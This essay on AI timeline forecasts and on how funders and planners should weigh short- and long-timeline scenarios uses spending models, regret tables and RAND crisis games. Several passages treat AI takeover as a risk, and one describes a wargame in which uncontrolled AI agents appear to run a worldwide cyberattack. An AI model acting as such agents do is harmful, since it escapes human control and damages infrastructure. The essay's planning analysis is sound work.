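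*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the AI companies. It uses more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations and over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work by people experienced in those jobs. Performance rose gradually across nearly all tasks, like a tide, with little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI would suddenly master one narrow group of tasks after another. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will have success rates of 88 to 97% on most such tasks by 2030.

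This supports the view that current methods will be enough, since progress hasn't obviously stopped on any group of text-based tasks. But Mertens and colleagues chose only tasks that language models could attempt, and counted work of minimally sufficient quality as success. Whole jobs are also harder than single tasks. If a project has 20 steps and AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it completes them all without error only 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Either a person or the AI itself would have to find the mistakes, and the AI would have to learn how.

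### How fast AI spreads

A forecaster can expect AGI in 2028 and still think that the world of 2040 will look familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of this view, based on the arguments about reliability and institutional adaptation discussed earlier. Future Matters summarises a related argument that the economist Eli Dourado made in 2023. Housing, energy, transport and health care make up much of the economy, and they have grown slowly, mainly because of regulation, lawsuits and public opposition. Even if an AI designed a better apartment block, for example, neighbours could still stop it from being built.

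People who expect fast diffusion think a sufficiently capable AI would get around such obstacles or make them too costly to keep. Neither side has decisive evidence, because such an AI doesn't exist yet. The share of work done with AI has grown somewhat faster than the LEAP panel expected, but the level at the end of 2025, 5.7% of tasks, is also consistent with slow diffusion.

A planner persuaded by Dourado should expect slow adjustment but shouldn't conclude that the window for action is long, because lock-in could happen before AI is widely adopted.

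### How fast takeoff would be

METR's November report mainly changed minds about takeoff, since it is about AI speeding up AI research. The strongest reaction came from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. In three days of talks and a long interview with Patel, Christiano said very rapid progress was likely very soon and that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. If he is right, the time to act could run out before the shortest period in the lock-in scenario begins.

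Mowshowitz is a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed at the end of 2028. Mowshowitz expects AI that can do all digital work to follow soon after SAR. Much of the November excitement seemed to Mowshowitz to be people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. This is a useful check on the new forecasts, because anyone who already believed those reports learned little from METR and had no reason to change their dates by several years.

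Tadepalli is still sceptical about 2027, and Davidson holds a view between the two camps. They all think AI is speeding up research, but they disagree about whether that speedup will reinforce itself.

Forecasters who give the same date can still disagree about the reasons for it. In the survey wave covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists gave similar numbers for very different reasons. One person might expect AI to automate research soon but run short of chips, while another might expect plenty of chips but doubt that AI can choose good questions. A surge in chip production should change the first person's forecast but not the second's.

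Modest differences on the three questions also compound. Suppose transforming the economy by 2035 requires current methods to be enough, takeoff to be fast and AI to spread quickly. A forecaster who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 51% overall. One who gives each a 50% chance gets 12.5%, about a quarter as much.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In his essay for Forethought, Ord says he thinks it is a mistake to pick a side, and gives two reasons to spread probability widely. The first is that well-informed, intelligent people disagree, and many of them come from different fields with different evidence. Anyone who gives a narrow range would need great confidence that they see more clearly than those on the other side. The second is that most of these people are themselves very uncertain. When Epoch AI compared the leading forecasts of transformative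 AI in 2023, every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. The same year, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew a curve for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal.

Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks quoting a single year is risky because most people hear "2030" as a promise and stop trusting whoever said it if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then.

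One objection to Ord's essay is that it predates METR's report, and a distribution should narrow as evidence comes in. Todd's comparison also suggests that some groups of experts consistently predicted slower progress than occurred, so weighting everyone equally pulls the forecast towards people with worse recent records. The experts are not independent, since many of them rely on the same few sources of data. And a range of 3 to 100 years excludes so little that hardly any outcome could prove it wrong.

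We can roughly calculate how much the curve should change. Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If METR's findings were three times as likely in a world where it does as in one where it doesn't, the 20% would rise to 43%, and the chance that it comes after 2038 would fall from 50% to about 36%. If the findings were ten times as likely, the chance for the first five years would be 71% and the distribution would be narrow. A partly redacted assessment of a single company, with a central estimate that could be 1.3 or 3, doesn't seem strong enough to justify a factor of ten. The objection is right that the curve should lean earlier than it did at the start of the year, but the long tail remains because most of what could delay transformation by decades lies outside the laboratory METR visited.

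### Mixing two forecasters

A planner who can't decide between two experts can combine their forecasts. Suppose two forecasters, X and Y, estimate how many years remain before the window closes. X expects a fast takeoff with lock-in soon after, while Y expects obstacles at every stage.

| Years until the window closes | X | Y | Equal mix | 80% weight on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 41% |
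| 5 to 15 | 25% | 20% | 22.5% | 24% |
| 15 to 20 | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 6% |
| 20 to 50 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 16% |
| Over 50, or never | 10% | 25% | 17.5% | 13% |

Each number in the mix is a weighted average of the two forecasts. For example, with 80% weight on X, the chance for the first five years is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%.

X's median is 5 years, and Y's is about 31 if the probability within each period is evenly spread. The equal mix has a median of 15 years, which neither forecaster considers especially likely, and a plan built around that date would suit neither forecast. The mix's full column of probabilities is more useful than its median. Half the probability falls within 15 years and 42.5% beyond 20, so a planner who prepared for only one of these outcomes would ignore a nearly even chance of the other.

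Under the equal mix, the years from 15 to 20 average 1.5% each, compared with about 0.8% for the years from 20 to 50. The earlier period looks like a gap in the table only because it is short. A planner who skips it because it belongs to neither scenario leaves out some fairly likely years.

Planners should adjust the weights as evidence arrives. A planner who starts with equal trust in X and Y, then sees something four times as likely on X's view as on Y's, should move to 80% on X. Even after that large shift, 29% of the probability still lies beyond 20 years. Complete trust in X would lower that only to 20%, the probability X gives.

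Whether a finding counts as evidence for X over Y depends on why they disagree. If Y doubts that AI can speed up its own development, METR's report should considerably reduce the weight given to Y. If Y already expected AI to do so but thinks courts, voters and rival governments will keep the power to reverse what AI companies do, the report should change the weights given to X and Y very little.

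## Analyses of how much weight each scenario deserves

A planner who has put a probability on each scenario still has to decide how much effort to spend on each. Dividing it in proportion to the probabilities would be a mistake if the same effort achieves far more in one scenario than in the other. *Leverage* is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario turns out to be the real one, and a scenario's weight depends on both factors:

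**weight = probability of the scenario × leverage in it**

Suppose a planner gives the lock-in scenario a 30% chance and the adjustment scenario 70%. The planner also expects a year of work to achieve four times as much in the lock-in scenario, because few other people would have prepared for it. The weights are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for lock-in and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for adjustment, so the next year of work should go to the lock-in scenario, even though it is less likely.

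Later years of work may do less good than earlier ones, because the first people to take up a neglected problem do the easiest and most useful tasks. If each doubling of effort does a fixed amount of good, and that amount is four times as large in the lock-in scenario as in the adjustment scenario, the best split of effort matches the scenarios' weights, about 63% for lock-in and 37% for adjustment.

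### Preventing a takeover or improving what follows

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill tried to put numbers on leverage in their January 2026 research note for Forethought. On their scale, a future after an AI takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The expected value of the future is then the chance of avoiding a takeover multiplied by the value of the future if people do avoid one. Someone can raise either number:

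- **Takeover work: gain = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover**
- **Trajectory work: gain = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover**

Trajectory work includes preventing coups and helping societies reason well about what they want. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% and a future without a takeover is worth 0.3. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point then adds 0.003 to expected value, while raising the value of that future by 0.01 adds 0.007.

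People who favour focusing on short timelines often argue that they can reduce the risk of AI takeover most if AI arrives soon. Taylor and MacAskill reply that this reduction in risk has to be multiplied by how good the future would be without an AI takeover. Preventing one achieves little if a dictator then seizes the world, and the chance of that also depends on when AI arrives.

### Estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

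One analysis compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have done it, and few governments or industries outside software will have adopted much AI. By 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, and people will have lived for a decade with AI as capable as today's. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

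The value of the future without a takeover is the product of four probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. Each cell lists Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
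| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can strike fair bargains with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Product** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.157 / 0.042** |

Taylor's first figure combines several estimates for 2027. The United States is given an 85% chance of a decisive lead over every rival, and a 22% chance of a coup if it has that lead. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead, and roughly a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it has one. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes.

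The published note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four factors multiply to 0.157. On Taylor's figures, the future is therefore about 1.75 times as valuable if automation comes in 2035 as if it comes in 2045, not 1.93 times as the note states. On MacAskill's figures, the ratio is about 1.6. Both still rank 2035 first. Compared with automation in 2027, the future is about 30% more valuable on Taylor's figures and a little over 50% more valuable on MacAskill's if automation comes in 2035.

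The ranking of 2027 and 2045 is much less secure. More than half of Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045 comes from the last factor, which falls from 55% to 40%, partly because Taylor worries about AI-driven changes in values that people would not endorse. If that factor stayed at 55%, the product for 2045 would be about 0.216, slightly above the product for 2027. Taylor calls the numbers in that row "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his.

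They both began by expecting the future to be better on longer timelines, because short ones seem so chaotic, but changed their minds after considering how much more likely China would be to lead. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They also set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if all else goes well, to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it varies. The formula seems more useful than the estimates because planners can substitute their own numbers, for example if they doubt that Chinese leadership would be so much worse.

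MacAskill's products are also about a quarter of Taylor's, mainly because he doubts that powerful people will have good enough values. With his figure for 2035, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds only about 0.0007 to the product. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70%, raising the value of the future by 0.01 adds 0.007, ten times as much. So two people who agree on every date can still want to fund quite different work.

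### Which date suits whom

The products imply that someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 should favour work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk by at least about 1.3 to 1.6 points there. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. On a short timeline, capable people are scarcer than money because nobody can train many new researchers in a year.

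Funders, by contrast, can do more with longer timelines, because new organisations can't absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. They can pay for more organisations, and perhaps for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can still control. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders of work on takeover risk to focus on arrival dates near 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour the 2045 scenario for trajectory work. A takeover seems less likely on longer timelines, since more people will have worked on preventing one and takeoff will probably be slower. Improvements to the future are therefore more likely to matter. However, today's methods might be unusually safe because they start by training models on human writing, and a later method might not. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell whether people would be able to improve the future more in 2045. People would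 understand the problem better by then, but safety researchers would probably have less influence over a government project, or a Chinese one, than they have over today's companies.

These figures don't include the probability of each date, which Taylor and MacAskill leave to the reader. A funder who considers 2027 twice as likely as 2035 can halve the thresholds, and should favour 2027 if they can reduce risk there by at least 65 to 80% as much as in 2035. The note also predates the autumn's evidence that AI research has sped up, which raises the probability of the early dates but doesn't obviously change the leverage on each.

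### The case for favouring short timelines

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, observes that people have argued far more about which timelines are likely than about those in which they can have the most impact. Delaney finds four reasons to lean towards short timelines. If transformative AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on AI safety, so each contributes more. The world will also be easier to predict, and a planner can already identify the companies and officials who will matter. The danger may also be greater. Finally, someone who wrongly expects transformative AI in 2028 has time to make a new plan, unlike someone who wrongly expects it in 2045.

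Some critics of Ord's essay on broad timelines argue that most people should focus on short timelines. In their experience, work that assumes AI will arrive early remains fairly useful if it arrives late, while the reverse is less true. They add that plans for short timelines tend to be better because they can be concrete, whereas nobody can picture the world that plans for long timelines must address. One critic complains that researchers working on problems other than alignment hardly ever ask how those problems would be solved if AI came soon, and considers a pause in AI development the best available answer.

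The argument from danger can support either side. Forecasters often assume that the chance of success rises with effort along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. On the standard version, a little extra effort raises the chance in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance without it. Extra effort therefore matters most when success and failure are equally likely.

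| | Chance of success if AI comes early | Chance if it comes late | Where extra effort does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 90% | Early, by a factor of 2.8 |
| Pessimist | 5% | 40% | Late, by a factor of 5 |

The optimist works on an early arrival because a late one will probably go well anyway, while the pessimist thinks an early arrival is nearly hopeless and so works on a late one. Delaney lists both arguments, which are consistent because they start from different beliefs about the risk. A planner who cites danger as a reason to focus on short timelines should therefore estimate how great the danger is, not just believe that it is higher than on long ones.

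### The case for favouring long timelines

Taylor and MacAskill put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, at 10 to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. Many people in the field are also early in their careers and will have far more influence in ten years. But a movement can also fade or change its aims, and some of the growth would be redundant because governments would have more time to notice the problem themselves.

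Some work also has to happen in sequence. An international agreement may need trust between negotiators, then a small agreement, then a larger one, and extra money won't make those steps happen at once. This is the main problem with the advice to do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later. The advice is sound for work that people can postpone, such as writing a regulation for a technology that doesn't exist yet, but not for a ten-year apprenticeship, because someone who starts in 2031 finishes in 2041 no matter what they have learned about AI progress.

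Political conditions may improve as well. Delaney suggests that people who expect nothing from the present American administration should put more effort into plans that would produce results under a later one. And if the best futures require careful preparation, more can be gained in scenarios that leave time for it, though the greater chance that an autocracy leads AI development in those scenarios counts against this.

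Delaney gives slightly more weight to short timelines and proposes planning for the 30th percentile of one's own forecast, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That was around the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, and it falls between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, and it has the usual flaw of relying on a single date, but it is a reasonable correction for someone who plans around a median. It also need not apply to everyone. Even with the same forecast, staff at AI companies are well placed for an early arrival and secondary-school students for a late one.

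In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from the credible range to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year. People who already work on AI risk may have the opposite fault, having prepared so heavily for an early arrival that they are in effect betting on it. Ord admits that he can't see the whole portfolio of their work, and nobody seems to have measured it.

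### The lead-time discount

A project with a five-year *lead time*, the time before it has its effect, does no good if the window closes after three years. The simplest correction is

**discounted value = value if ready in time × chance that the window outlasts the lead time**

This is how Ord concludes that a book with a five-year lead time keeps 80% of its value. That figure is much lower under the November forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, so if its arrival is the deadline, even a project that finishes at the end of 2027 keeps only 35 to 65% of its value.

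A book begun in December 2026 would have its effect in December 2031, and TED-AI might arrive in the four years between. The forecasters' summary figure isn't enough to determine how likely that is. The book keeps 28 to 52% of its value if those years contain a fifth of the remaining probability, and 18 to 33% if they contain half. The loss is much smaller if people can still shape the outcome for some years after TED-AI arrives.

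| Lock-in delay after TED-AI | The book is in time if TED-AI arrives after | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | December 2031 | 18 to 52% |
| 4 years | December 2027 | 35 to 65% |
| 5 years or more | December 2026 | Nearly all |

The disputed length of the lock-in delay therefore matters at least as much as the arrival forecasts, both for the book and for the funder's fifteen-year training programme. With a ten-year delay, the chance that the programme's students are in time is also 18 to 52%, probably still above the 20% it needs. With no delay, TED-AI would have to arrive after 2041 for them to be in time, and the programme would be hard to defend on the November forecasts.

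A heavily discounted project can still be the best choice. If it keeps half its value after the discount, its undiscounted value has to be twice that of the best immediate alternative. If it keeps 18%, its undiscounted value has to be between five and six times as high. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best after discounting about half the time. He assumed an 80% chance of having five years, so his guess is too high for anyone who accepts the November forecasts and expects a short lock-in delay.

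Two slow projects in Ord's career succeeded. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, but he now considers it one of the best things he has done. These cases show how much slow work can achieve, but not how likely a project begun today is to finish before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI didn't arrive in those years, so every project begun then had time to finish.

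The formula also assumes that a project has no value if it is late or unfinished, which is rarely quite right. A doctoral student publishes papers before graduating, and a training programme can send out its first graduates after three years. A planner should discount each part of the benefit according to when it arrives.

### Models of when to spend

A funder also has to decide whether to spend now or invest the money and spend it later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The model works as follows:

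1. Money that the funder doesn't spend earns a return, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.
2. The funder spends the rest on research and on influence over AI developers. Doubling a year's spending on research raises that year's progress by only 23%, and for influence the figure is 15%. Influence also fades, losing half its strength in about 2.8 years.
3. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.
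4. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest value of

**U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt**

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if it does, and *d* is a discount rate of 2% a year for other disasters that would make the work pointless. The integral adds up the chance of success over every possible arrival date. The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

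| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | 6 to 8% | 5 to 9% |

The last row gives ranges because the paper is inconsistent about the hard cases. Because the curve is S-shaped, difficulty affects spending in opposite ways on short and long timelines. When the problem is hard and time is short, a funder has to spend heavily to get anywhere near the steep part of the curve. A funder with decades to work on the same problem does better to save until it can afford to reach that part.

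At the time, funders were spending at most about 3% of their capital a year on AI risk, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend more in nearly every case. When they ran the model with nearly all its inputs uncertain at once, the best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best simple schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. A funder who takes long timelines seriously can't spend a third of its money each year, because little would be left if timelines turned out to be long. However, those runs used few samples and relied on forecasts from 2022, and today's forecasts would raise the rate.

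The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness to be that it leaves out safety research that other people pay for. It also leaves out any chance that spending could delay AGI. The assumption that capital would grow smoothly soon looked optimistic, because more than half of the starting capital belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month.

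In a second version of the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, teams work hardest after the most likely year for AGI has passed. A reader of the paper's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum found this puzzling and asked whether it discredits the model. The result seems less strange because AI forecasts are so skewed that most of the probability lies after that year, and the teams have grown by then.

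*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also finds, in a toy model, that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but under its assumptions the best rate is lower and never exceeds 5% a year. The finding that shorter timelines call for faster spending is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), estimated how much being wrong about timelines lowers a funder's chance of success. It compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder that went from near certainty in the 2039 forecast to near certainty in the 2027 one, and changed its spending to match, would raise its expected chance of success by 35 to 40%. The opposite switch would raise it by 20%. But a shift of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence made almost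 no difference, and neither did moving from 40% to 60%. If that holds more generally, planners should worry about being badly overconfident but needn't spend months deciding between 45% and 55%.

### Saving money for the takeoff

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about early research, MacAskill and Davidson argue that a donor who expects transformative AI could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing in it. They deny that donors must spend their money before AGI arrives, and think most philanthropic money should be spent during the takeoff, when it could pay for huge numbers of AI workers.

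According to *contra macaskill on saving money for the intelligence*, a draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. The reply proposes 30 to 50%, mainly because other donors hold the same investments. Suppose a donor has $1 billion now and could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding in the field. If AI shares rise tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will grow to $1 trillion. The donor's share will fall from half to about 1%.

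This objection is good if a donor's share of the total is what matters, but weaker if AI labour creates so many new ways to spend money well that the total hardly matters. The reply also expresses doubt that people will still be in control at that stage, and describes handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment as close to letting AI take over. This is a dispute about the lock-in delay, because money saved for the takeoff is valuable only if people can still direct it then.

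Organisations also need time to learn how to use money. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late, since advocacy groups may need years to earn policymakers' trust. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has acted on similar reasoning. In 2025 it committed $351 million to AI safety, security and training new people for the field, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It has a team that plans only for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. This is close to what the weighting rule recommends for a large organisation, which can assign specialists to each scenario.

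### An example with three kinds of work

Suppose a funder has to choose between fast work that pays off within a few years, slow work that pays off after decades, and robust work that does reasonably well either way. The numbers below are invented. They measure how much good the whole budget would do in each scenario. They already include leverage and lead time, so the funder needn't adjust for those again.

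| | Lock-in scenario | Adjustment scenario | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast work | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Slow work | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Robust work | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Half fast, half slow | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The *expected value* of each option is the average of its two payoffs, weighted by probability. If *p* is the probability of the lock-in scenario, the expected value is 3 + 7*p* for fast work, 12 − 11*p* for slow work and 8 − *p* for robust work. Robust work beats slow work when *p* is above 0.40 and beats fast work when *p* is below 0.625. Between those values it has the highest expected value, even though it doesn't have the highest payoff in either scenario. If the two scenarios are equally likely, its expected value is 7.5, compared with 6.5 for each of the others.

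In the earlier mix of two forecasters, equal weight on both gave a 50% chance that the window closes within 15 years, so the funder should choose robust work. If evidence moves 80% of the weight to the forecaster who expects early lock-in, the chance rises to 65%, and fast work has a higher expected value than robust work, 7.55 against 7.35. Even after this large change of mind, switching to fast work gains only 0.2, which fits Cook's finding that moderate errors about timelines lose little value. Staying with slow work at that point would lose much more, since its expected value is only 4.85.

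*Regret* is how far an option falls short of the best one for the scenario that occurs. If the funder chooses slow work and lock-in occurs, the regret is 10 − 1 = 9. Robust work has a regret of 3 under lock-in and 4 under adjustment, so its largest regret is 4. A funder with no idea of the probabilities can choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again robust work.

However, the rule does not take probability into account. A funder following it would still choose robust work if the chance of lock-in were 95%, even though fast work would then have an expected value of 9.65 and robust work 7.05. The rule is most useful as a check when a funder relies on a probability that could easily be wrong.

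Waiting for better evidence could also be valuable. If the funder could learn for certain which scenario was real before choosing, it would get 10 or 12, an average of 11 at even odds, compared with 7.5 from robust work. But Ord doubts that the uncertainty will be resolved before the events begin, and by then only fast work may still be possible.

### If no good robust option exists

An option can have some value in both scenarios without being robust. Suppose the third kind of work returned 6 in each. At even odds, its expected value would be lower than that of either fast or slow work, and it wouldn't have the highest expected value at any other odds. Its largest regret would be 6, which is more than that of an even split between fast and slow work.

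If fast and slow work are the only options, fast work has the higher expected value when the chance of lock-in is above one half, and slow work does when it is below. At exactly one half, both options and every mixture of them score 6.5. At any other probability, splitting the budget lowers expected value compared with funding only the better option. If the chance of lock-in is 70%, fast work scores 7.9 and the even split 6.1, so a funder that splits evenly gives up 1.8 in expected value to cut its largest regret from 9 to 4.5. A foundation that cares only about expected value shouldn't make that trade, but a government that can't risk being unprepared for either scenario might.

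These figures assume that half the money does half the good. Usually it does more than half, because funders choose the best projects first. If half the budget achieved 70% of what the whole would, an even split would score 0.7 × (10 + 1) = 7.7 in the lock-in scenario and 0.7 × (3 + 12) = 10.5 in the adjustment scenario, beating the original robust work in both. A large funder can therefore prepare well for either scenario without funding any robust projects, provided that it has good specialised projects for each. An individual has much less scope to divide a career this way, and so has more to gain from finding work that is valuable in both scenarios.

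## Interventions tested against both scenarios

In the invented example, the funder could pick robust work from a table. Finding out whether such work exists requires assessing how real proposals would do if the window closed in 2034 and if it stayed open until 2060. Planners of flood defences and water supplies have long faced the same difficulty, and some of their methods don't require agreement on the probabilities first.

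### Planning without agreed probabilities

Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the plan that suits it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that this can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world changes fast. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND instead start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. Their method, *robust decision making*, works roughly as follows:

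1. The planners write down their goals, their options and what they don't know.
2. A computer runs each option through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, without weighting them by likelihood.
3. The analysts work out what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. The planners change the option to deal with those failures, or decide that they can accept them, and run it again.

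To test the funder's training programme, suppose TED-AI could arrive at the end of any year from 2027 to 2046, and lock-in could follow after any whole number of years from 0 to 19. That gives 400 possible futures. Students who are ready at the end of 2041 are too late in 120 of them, because lock-in has happened by then. Some futures are much more believable than others, so this count doesn't give the probability that the students will be too late. But the funder thinks the programme would do five times as much good as the alternative if the students are ready in time, so it should drop the programme only if it considers those 120 futures more than 80% likely in total. It could also have a first group finish at the end of 2031, which would be too late in only 15 futures.

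The test depends on which futures are listed, and this list omits one that Kokotajlo warns about, in which the decisive mistake comes before TED-AI. Still, people who disagree about timelines can use the same list, and may find they disagree about less than they thought. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes that such methods can repair "fractured conversations" among experts, officials and the public.

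Dutch water planners use a related method, *adaptive pathways*, for plans that unfold in stages. A dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by one metre, and the planners don't need to know whether that will happen in 2070 or 2120. They decide now what to build next, which measurement will trigger construction, and what they must do meanwhile to keep the option open, such as reserving land. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for building.

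With AI, that requirement is severe. If a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the horizon at which to start work on a safeguard is

**starting horizon = horizon at which the safeguard must be ready ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)**

Suppose a safeguard must be ready when AI can complete a two-week project (80 hours of work) four times in five, and the length of task AI can complete at that success rate, its horizon, doubles every four months. If the safeguard takes a year to build, work must start when the horizon is 10 hours. If it takes two years, work must start when the horizon is 1.25 hours, a level that AI passed in the spring of 2026.

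Sarma and colleagues suggest two signals for reconsidering long timelines: AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because people dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. That history could also support stronger commitments. A compromise is to commit in advance to making a decision but leave the response open, for example by requiring a parliament to vote on what to do within 60 days of a signal.

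### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" games test governments rather than plans. In each two-hour game, players act as senior American officials facing a sudden crisis and recommend a response to the president. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to roughly 13 players per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total since then in the hundreds.

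*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one game. The players first learn that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for support. Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

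*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another game, in which AI agents that nobody controls appear to be behind a worldwide cyberattack. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the AI was to blame. The players wanted governments to develop rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any such crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a game about a biological crisis led to similar requests, including early warning systems.

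A few runs with invited players can't show how likely any of these crises is, or what real officials would do. They are better evidence of what a government would lack when a crisis hit, and players kept asking for things that take months or years to build. The format also favours the lock-in scenario, because a two-hour emergency can't show how a country would cope with thirty years of slow change.

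### Five scenarios from Brussels

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *The future of AI*, which sets out five narrative scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios vary mainly in whether AI research automates itself or levels off, and in whether one actor or many control advanced AI. CFG's staff drafted the scenarios and revised them after structured feedback from outside experts.

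In the scenario called Plateau, progress flattens by late 2026 because companies run out of good data. That hasn't happened, but the scenario's two endings are still useful for testing a ban on openly publishing large models. In the first, the leading company's last huge training run disappoints, investors pull out, and people gradually learn to use cheap models that run on their own laptops. In the second, the run succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards. Governments then impose the ban, but copies are already everywhere. An earlier ban would have prevented much of the harm in the second ending and much of the benefit in the first.

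CFG concludes that no scenario is business as usual, because even wide use of existing AI would change work and culture. It also warns that power may concentrate in the companies that supply models, chips and data centres. But both Plateau endings finish by mid-2029, so they test preparations for the next few years, not for a generation-long adjustment.

### RAND's two kinds of policy

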